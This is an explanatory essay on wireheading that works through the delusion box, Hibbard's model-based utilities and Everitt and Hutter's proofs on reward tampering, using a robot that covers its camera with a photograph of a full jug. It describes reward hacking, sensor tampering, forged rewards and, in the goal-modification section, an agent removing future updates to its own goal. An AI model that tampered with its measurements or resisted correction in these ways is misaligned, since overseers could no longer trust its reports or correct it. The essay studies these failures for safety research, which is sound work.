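# Whether Rewards Defined in a Learned Latent Space Prevent Wireheading

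## Wireheading and the ways an agent's goal can be defined

Wireheading is a failure in which an agent raises its measured reward by interfering with the measurement, without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner ran a wire into the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the animal send current through it by pushing a bar. Hibbard (2012) recalls in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the rats neglected eating to keep the current coming. A machine that learns from a reward can similarly interfere with its reward signal. To prevent this, some theorists have proposed defining the agent's goal over its own model of the world instead of its sensor readings. Many current learning systems compute their reward from internal vectors instead of raw images, which looks much like this proposal. Whether it gives the same protection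 depends on how these systems represent the world and how they learn those representations.

### Agents, rewards and models

An agent acts on an environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as moving a gripper, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The state is the full situation of the environment at that moment, including whatever no sensor picks up. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the state as s and the observation it generates as o. The observation often leaves out parts of the state, and the agent has access only to its history of observations and actions. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In the systems discussed here, the policy is learned and is usually a neural network.

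Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward, a number that scores each step. The policy is trained to maximize the discounted return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, one policy can serve many goals because it also receives a goal as input, such as a picture of the desired outcome. The reward then depends on whether the agent has reached that goal or how close it is.

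A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how the environment responds to its actions. Because camera images are large, an agent often also has an encoder, a learned function that turns an observation into a much shorter vector. The latent state is the vector the agent uses to represent its current situation. It may come straight from the encoder, or from a world model that updates it at every step. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that the current image is often not enough, because the sensors may show only part of the environment. The latent state then has to summarize past observations and actions well enough to predict what will come next. A latent reward is a reward that the system computes from latent states, for example from how close the current latent state is to that of a goal image.

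### The jug example

Suppose a robot has to fill a jug with water, and one camera is pointed at the jug. A program outside the robot inspects each image and sends a reward of 1 if the image shows a full jug and 0 otherwise. The robot can open the tap. It can also put a photograph of a full jug in front of the lens, which produces an image identical to a real view of a full jug.

Two facts describe the situation, whether the jug is full and whether the lens is clear. Together they make four states.

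| Jug | Lens | Camera image | Score from the image | Score from the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | clear | full jug | 1 | 1 |
| empty | clear | empty jug | 0 | 0 |
| full | covered | full jug | 1 | 1 |
| empty | covered | full jug | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four states produce the same image. Murphy uses the term perceptual aliasing for a single image that fits several states, and his example is a view of a door that could be in many different places. The robot with the photograph differs because it can cause the confusion itself and is rewarded for doing so. The two scores differ only in the last row, where the jug is empty and the lens is covered. The right-hand column depends on the inner state, which is everything in the environment's state except the condition of the agent's sensors. In this example, the inner state is the water level.

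*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a very similar case, a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for diamonds and can add fake diamonds to its own view, as if it had taped little pictures to part of its camera lens. The paper points out that the camera still works, since the image shows whatever is in front of the lens. The pictures break only the relation between the image and the feature of the world that the task is about, so a test of whether the camera works would find nothing wrong.

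Authors define these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function (editing the program that scores the images) from tampering with its input (the photograph), and they mention "wireheading" as a common name for the former. Here, both count as wireheading, and sensor tampering is the form in which the agent changes what its sensors report. Reward hacking is a broader category. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), it covers any exploitation of a badly specified reward, including cases where the measurement works as designed but captures the intended objective poorly, and wireheading is the subset in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. The distinction is not always clear. One of the paper's examples of reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an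 object so that the object looked grasped, much like holding up a photograph.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the standard formal treatment of the problem, the delusion box. The environment is split into an inner environment, which produces observations, and the box, which the observations pass through before they reach the agent. The box applies a function d that maps observations to observations. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action on the inner environment and a program that the box will run as d. The program starts as the identity function, so observations come through unchanged. In the jug example, covering the lens amounts to choosing a d that returns the picture of a full jug for every input.

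Ring and Orseau first consider a reward-seeking agent, whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. Such an agent can program the box to return a reward of 1 at every step. It does not know at the outset that a box exists, so let P be the probability it assigns to that, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. The argument then compares two bounds, which Hibbard restates as averages per step:

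- expected reward with the box ≥ P · 1 = P
- expected reward without the box ≤ r·P + (1 − P)

The first bound holds because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists, and the agent gets at least 0 if it doesn't. The second bound favors honest work by assuming that the agent gets r if a box exists and 1, the largest possible reward, if none does.

A robot that is good at filling jugs might have r = 0.8. At P = 0.5, the box brings at least 0.5 and honest work at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the comparison favours the tap. At P = 0.9, the box brings at least 0.9 and honest work at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.82, so the comparison favours the photograph. The two bounds are equal at P = 1/(2 − r), or about 0.83 for this robot. Since the bound for the box is a minimum and the bound for honest work is a maximum, 0.83 is the latest point at which the preference can flip, and it may well flip earlier.

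The formula also shows that being good at the task delays the switch but doesn't rule it out. A clumsy robot with r = 0.5 switches by the time P reaches 0.67, and an excellent one with r = 0.99 switches by the time P reaches 0.99. The threshold is below 1 for any r below 1. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires, which is a mild assumption for a robot that has once held a photograph in front of its camera and seen the reward change.

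Removing the reward signal does not help by itself. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward; its goal is a function of its observations, and reaching the goal after k steps is worth 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose one image of a full jug satisfies the goal and actually filling the jug takes five steps. The tap is then worth at most 1/32 and the photograph at least P/2, so the agent will use the photograph once P exceeds 1/16. This threshold is far lower than the reward-seeker's because faking is quicker than filling and the goal is worth more when reached sooner. A third agent, which earns utility by predicting its inputs correctly, uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids using the box constantly, because forged inputs hide the inner environment from it. Hibbard considers that exception too specialized to be of much use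 to people who want agents for a variety of human purposes.

Ring and Orseau present their case as "statements" and "arguments", not as theorems with proofs, and Hibbard remarks that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. The simple inequality also leaves out the information a goal-seeking agent loses by deceiving itself. A reward-seeking agent can forge the reward alone and let the rest of each observation through, but a goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, and so blinds itself. Everitt and colleagues note that this weakens the incentive wherever the agent and its reward function share one observation, because the agent may need the information. The incentive grows stronger again if the reward comes from a separate sensor. For example, a robot with one camera cannot see the jug overflow behind the photograph, but it would lose nothing if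 it had a second camera for steering.

A more basic reservation is that Ring and Orseau's agents are idealized planners that compute expected utility over all possible environments, which no real system does. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects the common expectation that trained policies will be reward optimizers. It addresses policy-gradient methods without a world model, which adjust a policy towards actions that led to reward and never require it to calculate how much reward a delusion box would give.

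Recent experiments suggest that when tampering carries little or no penalty, it can ruin a trained system even where correctly maximizing the reward would not mean giving up the task. A proof about ideal agents therefore covers only part of the danger. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, used PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to train agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Besides the task reward, the agents received an internal reward for relieving three artificial "needs", and in some runs an extra action reset those needs directly. The agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with that action available, and in 71 of 80 runs without it on the same random seeds. An ideal planner would not have failed in this way. Metoyer shows that an episode without a solution can receive a total reward of at most 0.75, and that on all 200 sampled layouts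 some trajectory that solved the task received more. The best trajectories found with the reset action available used it once or twice and then went on to the goal, whereas the trained agents kept choosing actions almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored task performance in every run.

### Reward signal, observation, model

The examples so far put the goal in two different places, and the theory offers one more.

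An agent's goal can be defined by a reward signal, a number the agent receives from outside. This is the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, and it can fail if the number or anything it depends on is corrupted. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* attributes the problem to the agent's evidence. If a large reward is meant to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

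The goal can instead be defined in terms of the agent's observations. The robot then receives no reward from outside and checks the camera images for a full jug itself. It has no reward channel to seize, but the photograph still fools it, and Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the same weakness. Both arrangements count as observation-based utility, since a reward the agent observes is also an observation, and the delusion box defeats both.

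Finally, the goal can be defined over the state of the agent's own model, which gives a model-based utility. Hibbard first proposed this for agents that have to learn how their environment works. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with chess. An agent that maximizes reward would try to make its sensors report a win, while an agent with a utility over board positions would try to reach a winning position. For the jug, such a utility would depend on the model's estimate of the water level, and the image would matter only as evidence for that estimate. If the model represents that the robot has covered the lens, the utility in the last row of the table is 0. Everitt and Hutter also point out that someone has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal representation, which may be very hard if the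 representation is opaque, as in a neural network.

Latent rewards seem to remove the need to specify a goal, such as a full jug, by hand in terms of neural activity, because a goal image can supply the vector. In Murphy's general picture of an agent, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its internal state with its internal goal. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes a world model's latent state as its account of the environment, "not merely" a compressed observation. If that description fits, a reward over latent states is defined over the model's account of the environment.

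The description does not fit every system that has a latent space. Some, such as RIG, encode only the current image and base reward on the distance between encoded images. Identical images give identical vectors, so the reward cannot distinguish the three states of the jug example that look alike to the camera. A world model that carries its latent state forward from step to step has more information, because its history includes the action of lifting the photograph even though the image does not reveal it. But the latent state may not retain that information, depending on what the model's training rewards it for keeping. This leaves open whether computing reward in a latent space defines the goal over the model's account of the world or only over a compressed form of the observation.

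## Hibbard's agent, whose utility is computed from its learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard looks for a kind of goal that gives an agent no reason to deceive itself. He begins with his own dogs, which are out of sight, though he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how the dogs really are, which he infers from what he has seen and heard. A model-based utility would give an artificial agent the same kind of goal. Hibbard supports the idea with two small worked examples, but acknowledges that they do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. Working through both by hand shows two separate reasons why his agent leaves the delusion box alone, only one of which comes from defining the goal over the model.

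### From history to model, and from model to utility

The agent first picks a model:

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations so far, and q is a candidate model, written as a program that may include randomness. P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions. ρ(q) is the probability the agent gave q at the outset. In his examples, Hibbard sets it to 2 to the power of minus the program's length, so shorter programs start with higher probabilities. The agent chooses the q with the largest product P(h | q)ρ(q), which by Bayes' theorem is also the most probable model given the history.

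A model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A model whose program is ten bits longer has a prior 1,024 times smaller, so the agent chooses it over the first only if it makes the history more than 1,024 times as probable. No model can do that with three observations, but a long history can justify a more complicated model.

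The agent then computes utility from the chosen model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

The history usually doesn't determine what happened out of sight, so the agent scores every possible sequence z of its model's internal states, weights each score by the probability of that z given the history, and adds up the results. Suppose the jug robot has put the photograph in front of the lens without opening the tap. Its model might assign a probability of 0.05 to the jug being full anyway, perhaps because somebody else filled it, and 0.95 to it being empty. The utility is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, although the camera shows a full jug.

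The robot gets this answer because h contains its actions as well as its observations. Hibbard's follow-up paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, gives this as the reason his result does not contradict Ring and Orseau's. Their self-deluding agents have utilities defined by observations alone, which cannot account for the agent having blocked its own view.

### A hidden variable and a way to overwrite the view

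Hibbard's first environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, and false otherwise, but with probability 0.01 this value is flipped. The agent observes s through the variable o and v through the variable p, but it doesn't observe r directly.

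The agent cannot influence s, r or v, but it has a switch, b. While b is on, o and p show whatever values the agent chooses, so b works as a simple delusion box. The agent also sets an action variable, a. Its utility is 1 when a equals the environment variable that o and p do not show, and 0 otherwise.

As long as s does not flip by chance, the variables normally run through a cycle of seven steps:

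| Step | o (shows s) | p (shows v) | r (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent sees only the columns for o and p. The pair 1, 0 appears at steps 1 and 4, but the next pair is 0, 0 after step 1 and 1, 1 after step 4. The visible pair therefore does not determine what follows, so a good model needs at least one more variable.

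The delusion box is further evidence that the agent has to model s and v as variables distinct from o and p, the observations that normally show them. Suppose the agent switches b on during steps 3 and 4 and makes o and p show 0, 0. When it switches b off again, it usually sees 1, 1 and then 0, 1, just as it would have without the interruption. The environment kept its place in the cycle while o and p showed something else, so that place cannot be stored in o and p. Similarly, a robot that takes the photograph down and finds the water at its old level has reason to model the water separately from the image.

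Hibbard argues that the agent is very likely to arrive at the true rules because they are the shortest ones that fit. He checked part of this with a short program that tested 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the minimal length. Only the true set reproduced the cycle (it appeared twice, since the order of r and v makes no difference). The agent could still infer a connection that doesn't exist if chance flips of s coincided with one of its actions.

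According to Proposition 3, an agent with this model will not switch b on. The agent's expected utility is the probability that r is true if it sets a to true, and the probability that r is false if it sets a to false. It picks the larger of the two, so its expected utility equals its confidence about r. With b off, the agent is certain of r, because r is a copy of the value of s that it saw one step earlier. (Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts the accuracy at 0.99, but the 1% flips affect s before it is copied, so by his equations it should be 1.) If the agent switches b on for a single step, it has to infer the missing s from older values and will be right 99% of the time. If it leaves b on for good, the errors build up until its guesses are no better than chance. Switching b on therefore lowers expected utility by 0.01 for one step, or by about 0.5 per step in the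 long run, with no offsetting gain.

### Predicting a variable the agent can see

In Hibbard's second example, the goal concerns a variable s, which the agent normally observes through o. The agent can again overwrite o. The variable s keeps its value for four steps, and then a coin toss decides its next value. The agent's utility is 1 when its previous action matches the current s, so it has to predict s.

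An agent that watches s can predict it correctly on three of every four steps and has to guess on the fourth, so its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps overwriting o never learns the result of any coin toss and averages 0.5. Hibbard's figure of 0.875 holds only if the agent sees the current value before predicting the next. In his formal framework, the agent acts before it receives that step's observation, so it has to guess on two of every four steps and averages 0.75, which is still higher than 0.5.

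But the agent could also alternate between watching and delusion. By looking once after each coin toss, it learns everything it can know until the next one, so it could overwrite o for the other three steps and lose no utility. The example therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid permanent delusion, but not delusion three quarters of the time.

### Where the aversion to delusion comes from

Hibbard argues that agents with model-based utilities must keep observing their environment, because they have to improve their estimates of it to maximize utility. In both of his examples, knowing the state is directly valuable because the agent earns utility by matching an action to it, but not every goal has this property.

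If the utility in the first environment is changed to 1 whenever r is true and 0 otherwise, the goal still refers to a hidden variable in the learned model, but the agent can't affect r. An agent that would assign r a probability of 0.5 without looking has an expected utility of 0.5. If it looks, it will find r true half the time, for a utility of 1, and false half the time, for a utility of 0, so the average is still 0.5. The same holds for any starting probability, because the beliefs an agent expects to have after an observation must average out to its current belief. Looking gives the agent information but doesn't raise its expected utility, so the agent is indifferent to the delusion box.

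Over a long run, the chance flips spread the environment evenly over all eight combinations of s, r and v, so each variable is true half the time. The averages for three possible goals are therefore:

| Utility is 1 when | b always off | b always on |
|---|---|---|
| o is true | 0.5 | 1 |
| r is true | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the action matches r | 1 | 0.5 |

Moving the goal from the observation to the model removes the gain from delusion (first row to second). Delusion causes a loss in the third row only because the agent must make a decision that depends on what it sees. Hibbard's Proposition 3 combines the two effects. The first alone removes the motive for wireheading, which agrees with what Everitt and Hutter later proved for utilities over the inner state. But an agent that is indifferent to delusion has no reason to keep its sensors clear, and a small incidental benefit, such as saving the energy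 needed to process real images, could lead it to cover them.

A robot whose goal is to have water in the jug falls between the second and third rows. It can affect the water, and it needs the camera to find the jug and determine when to close the tap. Covering the lens while pouring would reduce its expected utility. Once the jug is full and the level is steady, it could hang up the photograph without any such loss.

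Hibbard acknowledges that the aversion disappears in a deterministic environment, where an agent with an accurate model can calculate every later state and has no further use for observations. If s never flipped by chance in the first example, a few observations would tell the agent the value of r for all time. In his book, Hibbard answers that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent will ever predict it perfectly. That is a fair answer to the deterministic case, but it does not help with a goal such as "r is true", where the environment is already stochastic and the agent is indifferent because nothing it could do depends on what it would learn.

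Even to be indifferent, the agent must account for its own use of the switch. An agent that ignored b would mistake a forged o for the real s. Since r copies s, the agent could set o to 1 at every step, conclude that r was always true and assign itself a utility of 1. A robot whose model ignored the photograph would make the same mistake about the water, even if its utility were defined entirely over its model.

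### Attaching a goal to a model that does not exist yet

A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned anything. In chess this is easy, because the designer knows the rules and can program the model and the goal together. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility is impossible. Hibbard places the physical world between these extremes. There the designer can specify what matters, and the agent later looks for the part of its learned model that fits the specification, which may be a text description, an image, a sound, a table of numbers or almost anything else. In one of Hibbard's examples, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy. To compute it, the agent has to find John Smith in its model, and then his health.

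Hibbard assumes that the utility function comes with algorithms for this matching, but he does not explain how to do it. His examples hardly test the assumption, since only one variable in each learned model fits the description. He recognizes that a specification may fit nothing in the model, or several things. If it fits nothing, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case a match appears later.

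Matching the goal to the wrong variable would be harder to notice. Suppose the jug robot's designer specifies the goal with a picture of a full jug. A good model has one variable for the water level and another for what the camera shows, and the picture looks much more like what the camera shows. If the agent matches the goal to the camera variable, its utility depends on its observations again and the photograph earns a utility of 1. Learning a good model doesn't prevent this error, because the error is in the link between the goal and the model.

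The agent also needs the right experience to learn the difference between its observations and the environment. In the second example, the goal refers to the environment variable s, not to o, the agent's observation of it. The two always agree while b is off, and the agent can tell them apart because it has overwritten o for a step or two and then seen the old value return. If b had never been on, a program with the rule "o equals s" and a program with the rule "o equals s unless b is on" would give the agent's history exactly the same probability. The formula for λ would select the first program because it is shorter, so the agent's model would contain no delusion box. The agent would then neither seek out the box nor avoid it, and if it switched b on by accident, it would at first believe what it saw.

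Hibbard provides for this kind of experience with a separate training phase. Until some step M, the agent follows a training utility that directs it to learn the model, and then it switches to its real goal. The designer can choose M in advance, or the agent can switch once its predictions are accurate enough. Hibbard adds that in many real settings the agent should keep learning afterwards, for instance in alternating periods. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* goes further and proposes a first-stage agent that only learns a model and never acts in the world. Many separate, less capable agents supply the actions, so that the history still shows what actions do. Both designs select a model for its fit to the history and its brevity, so making the agent's utility look high does not help a model get selected.

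Everitt and colleagues, whose 2019 paper restates Hibbard's proposal as "belief-based rewards", add that the reward function can stop matching the model when the model changes. One model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Ordinary further training could switch the agent from the first model to the second, and a reward function written for the first would then encourage the opposite behavior, even though nothing in the world had changed. They also note that if the reward function misreads some of the agent's beliefs, the agent may be able to exploit the error by bringing about those beliefs. Removing the incentive to tamper with the camera therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exploit such errors.

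Finally, the model has to represent the things the goal is about. Everitt and colleagues note that training a model to predict observations favors tracking a task's progress only if some future observation could reveal that progress. Their grid world meets this requirement, because the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view and see the real ones again.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but he doesn't consider this a special weakness. He argues that an agent with a bad model would run into much simpler trouble first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself in the head. This is persuasive for errors that quickly hurt the agent, but less so for a robot that steers well, never drops a jug, and whose only failure is that it can't tell a full jug from a photograph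 of one. That error may have no bad consequences for the robot until it finds such a photograph.

### Whether the agent would change its own goal

An agent that can rewrite itself might adopt a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard addresses this possibility with Proposition 4. At every step, his agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow from then on. The value of a policy is the current utility plus the discounted value of what follows, all measured by the present utility function. According to the proposition, an agent that chooses the most valuable pair will always keep its present policy.

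The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to a new policy were worth strictly more than any option that keeps the old one. Then, even if the agent took the same action in both cases, the new policy would have to be worth more than the old after some later observation. This would require a better choice of action and successor at that point, but the old policy, by definition, already makes the best available choice there.

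Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The second assumption excludes a robot that could damage its own computer with its gripper. The third is important because Hibbard shows only that one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, as *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out. Other policies that the agent rates equally good might still modify themselves. Hibbard's result holds even for an agent that does not foresee how a modification will affect its later actions, and such an agent might ruin itself out of indifference. Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that do foresee these effects and judge the future by their current utility function. However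 such an agent breaks ties, every policy it changes into will still act optimally by the original utility function.

Neither result is specific to model-based utilities. A reward-seeking agent that judged its options the same way would also preserve its goal, and would still use the delusion box to pursue it. Everitt and colleagues state that their theorem covers changes to the utility function but does not settle whether the agent tampers with its percepts.

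This distinction also affects an argument that Hibbard thinks naturally supports his approach. In the 2013 note, Hibbard explains that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his motives refer to his model of the world. He predicts from this model that as an addict he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and that both would suffer. This prediction deters him because he judges the future by the motives he has now. Someone whose goals also concerned the world might still take the drug if he judged each future by the motives he would have by then.

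Hibbard's book describes a problem with keeping the present goal fixed. The learned model is always an approximation, so a utility function computed from it only approximates what the designers meant. Both should improve as the agent gathers experience. But an agent that maximizes its current utility may calculate that future updates would lead it to pursue something else, and so try to remove them from its design. In the 2012 paper, Hibbard had treated learning as unproblematic because the agent chooses its model based on its history rather than on future utility. In the book, he accepts that this is not enough if the agent can anticipate the updates and interfere with them. His two-stage design reduces the problem because the designers can make the model fairly accurate before any agent acts on it, but he considers a later design, in which the agent also models itself, a better solution.

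The book also describes a form of wireheading that even a perfect model would not prevent. Hibbard wants advanced agents to serve human values, so he has the agent compute utility by asking the people in its model to rate possible futures. The agent could then raise its utility by altering the people until they rated everything highly. In the jug example, if the goal were for the owner to believe the jug is full, the robot could show the owner the photograph, and its model would correctly represent both the empty jug and the satisfied owner. To prevent this, Hibbard has each future rated by the people as they were when the agent began to act, so that nothing the agent does to them later can change the score.

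## Everitt and Hutter's proofs and the conditions they rest on

Hibbard argued from two examples. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter turned the core of his argument into a theorem by splitting the environment's state into one part for the world and another for the agent's sensors. The proof is three lines long, so the result depends almost entirely on its premises, and a learned latent space puts those premises in doubt.

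### A state with two parts

In the 2016 set-up, the agent takes one action a, the environment ends up in a state s, and the agent receives one reward. A principal, the person or program that judges the outcome, sees the true state and issues an inner reward ř = u\*(s), where u\* is the principal's true utility function. The agent never sees ř and instead receives r = d(ř), where the delusion function d depends on the state. If the sensor is intact, d is the identity and r equals ř. If the agent has set its sensor to always report 1, d returns 1 for every ř.

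Each state is therefore a pair s = (š, d), where š is the inner state. Here d alters only the reward, whereas Ring and Orseau's box can replace the whole observation. In the jug example, š includes the water level, and putting the photograph in front of the lens changes d from the identity to the constant 1.

The agent has a belief B(s | a) about which state an action will lead to, and a belief B(r | s) about the reward it will observe there. An ordinary reinforcement learner and an agent with a utility function u value an action differently:

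- reward-maximizing agent: V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r
- utility agent: V_u(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

### Why an inner-state utility gives no reason to tamper

Theorem 22 concerns utility functions that depend only on the inner state, so that u(š, d) = u(š) for every delusion function d. For such a utility:

V_u(a) = Σ_š Σ_d B(š, d | a) u(š) = Σ_š B(š | a) u(š)

The first expression sums over the two parts of each state, the inner state š and the delusion function d. Because u(š) is the same for every d, adding up the probabilities over d gives the probability of š alone, and the delusion function drops out of the expression. Two actions with the same effect on the inner state therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor.

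Suppose the robot's tap works nine times out of ten, and there is a 5% chance that somebody else fills the jug:

| Action | Chance of a full jug | V_RL | V_u |
|---|---|---|---|
| open the tap, leave the lens clear | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| open the tap, then cover the lens | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| only cover the lens | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The reward-maximizing robot will use the photograph and has no reason to open the tap as well, while the utility robot opens the tap and is indifferent to the lens. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that such an agent could still wirehead by accident, or that somebody else could tamper with its sensors. They expect accidents to be rare because tampering normally takes deliberate action, which means giving up a chance to do something else. This is plausible when the robot has to fetch a photograph, but less plausible when its own arm can drift in front of the camera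 while it works.

The proof does not require the belief B to be accurate, so Theorem 22 rules out self-deception only when the agent knows it would be deceiving itself. If the robot's model did not account for the photograph, as in the variant of Hibbard's agent that ignores its own switch, the chance of a full jug in the last row would rise from 0.05 to 1, and V_u would rise with it.

### Why "defined over states" is not enough

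The condition of the sensor is part of the state, so a utility function can be defined over states and still reward tampering. Everitt and Hutter's Example 23 is the function

u_RL(s) = d(u′(s))

where u′ is some function that generates the inner reward. This is a perfectly good function of the state, but its value is whatever the sensor reports. In any state where d is the constant 1, the utility is 1, so an agent with this utility has as much reason to tamper as an ordinary reward maximizer. For the jug robot, "the camera shows a full jug" is such a utility. A designer who checked only that the goal was a function of the model's state would accept it along with "the jug is full".

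Functions of this kind are a particular problem for an agent that has to learn its utility function from rewards. Because u_RL always agrees with the observed reward, whether or not the agent has tampered with it, no reward can count as evidence against u_RL. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little prior probability to ever create enough incentive to wirehead, but they do not prove this.

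### Small dependence on the sensor, and what it means for an encoder

A learned utility function is unlikely to ignore the sensor completely, but Theorem 25 covers functions that nearly do. Suppose tampering changes the utility of any inner state by at most ε, so that |u(š, d) − u(š, identity)| ≤ ε for every š and d. The value V_u(a) then differs by at most ε from what it would be if the utility ignored tampering. The proof is the same as before, except that each term has an error of at most ε. The terms are weighted by probabilities that add to 1, so the error in the total is also at most ε.

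Two actions with the same effect on the inner state therefore differ in value by at most 2ε, so no agent gains more than that by deluding itself. The limit is ε if one of the actions leaves the sensor alone, because the value of that action contains no error. With ε = 0.1, only covering the lens is worth at most 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 to the jug robot, while opening the tap is still worth 0.9, so the robot still has more reason to open the tap. But opening the tap and then covering the lens could be worth up to 0.1 more than opening the tap alone. The robot was indifferent to covering the lens when ε was 0, and now it may prefer to cover it.

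How small ε must be depends on how difficult the task is. Here the robot would abandon the tap only if ε exceeded 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the tap worked only one time in ten, an ε above 0.05 could be enough for the robot to abandon it.

For a latent reward, ε is the largest change in reward that tampering can cause while the world stays the same. In the jug example, if the encoder sees only the current image, an empty jug behind the photograph earns R(full), the same reward as a full jug in plain view. Without the photograph, the empty jug earns R(empty). Tampering therefore changes the reward by R(full) − R(empty) without changing the water level, so ε must be at least that large. Better training can lower this minimum only by making the reward less sensitive to whether the jug is full or empty. A world model with memory may avoid this limit.

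ε is also a worst case over all inner states and all ways of tampering. An experiment that applies a few image changes to an encoder can show that ε is large, but it cannot show that ε is small everywhere. An agent that searches for high reward may find exactly the input that the experimenter left out. The error that matters is also narrower than the general inaccuracy Hibbard had in mind when he called any utility computed from a learned model an approximation. A reward that is too high by the same amount in every state misjudges the world but gives no reason to tamper.

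Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest keeping ε small by representing the state as a long string of bits, applying one small function to every short stretch of it, and adding up the results. If the condition of the sensor occupies only a few bits, it can affect only a few terms of the sum. This approach assumes that the string is laid out roughly like the real world, that the principal cares about all parts of the world about equally, and that tampering affects only a small part of the representation. The last assumption is hard to count on with an encoder, because a photograph in front of the only camera changes most of the encoder's input, and ordinary training does not confine the effect to a few coordinates of the latent vector.

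### An agent that learns its goal can steer the evidence

Writing a utility over inner states requires access to the agent's representation. Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of rewards, so they designed an agent that treats each reward as evidence about u\*. The agent starts with a probability C(u) for each candidate utility function and updates it to C(u | s, r) when it sees reward r in state s. It values an action by the utility it expects to assign to the outcome after this update:

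V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

Example 18 shows how this goes wrong in a game of chess. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions:

| | Neutral position | Agent loses | Prior C(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 0 | −1 | 2/3 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Under u₁, a loss gives a reward of −1, so a reward of 1 rules out u₁. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of u₂ becomes (1/3 × 1)/(2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1. The agent then values the lost game at 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the agent prefers to lose and forge the reward.

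Both candidate utilities depend only on the inner state, so the agent gains nothing by the route that Theorem 22 rules out. Instead, it has changed which utility function it expects to believe in. The design is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximizer, because once the agent has seen reward r in state s, the only utility functions it still considers possible are those with u(s) = r. Its expected utility is therefore always r.

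Everitt and Hutter's remedy compares two predictions of the reward. B(r | s) predicts what the sensor will report, while C(r | s), computed from the candidate utilities, predicts what it would report if it had not been tampered with. An action is consistency-preserving if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to, and the agent may choose only among such actions. In the lost position, C gives a reward of −1 a probability of 2/3 and a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3. If the agent forges a reward of 1, B(r = 1 | s) is 1 but C(r = 1 | s) is still 1/3, so the constraint excludes the forgery.

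Example 19 evaluates the remaining choice. If the agent loses with its sensor intact, it expects to see −1 with probability 2/3 and conclude that u₁ is true, or to see 1 with probability 1/3 and conclude that u₂ is true. The value of losing is therefore 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent now tries not to lose.

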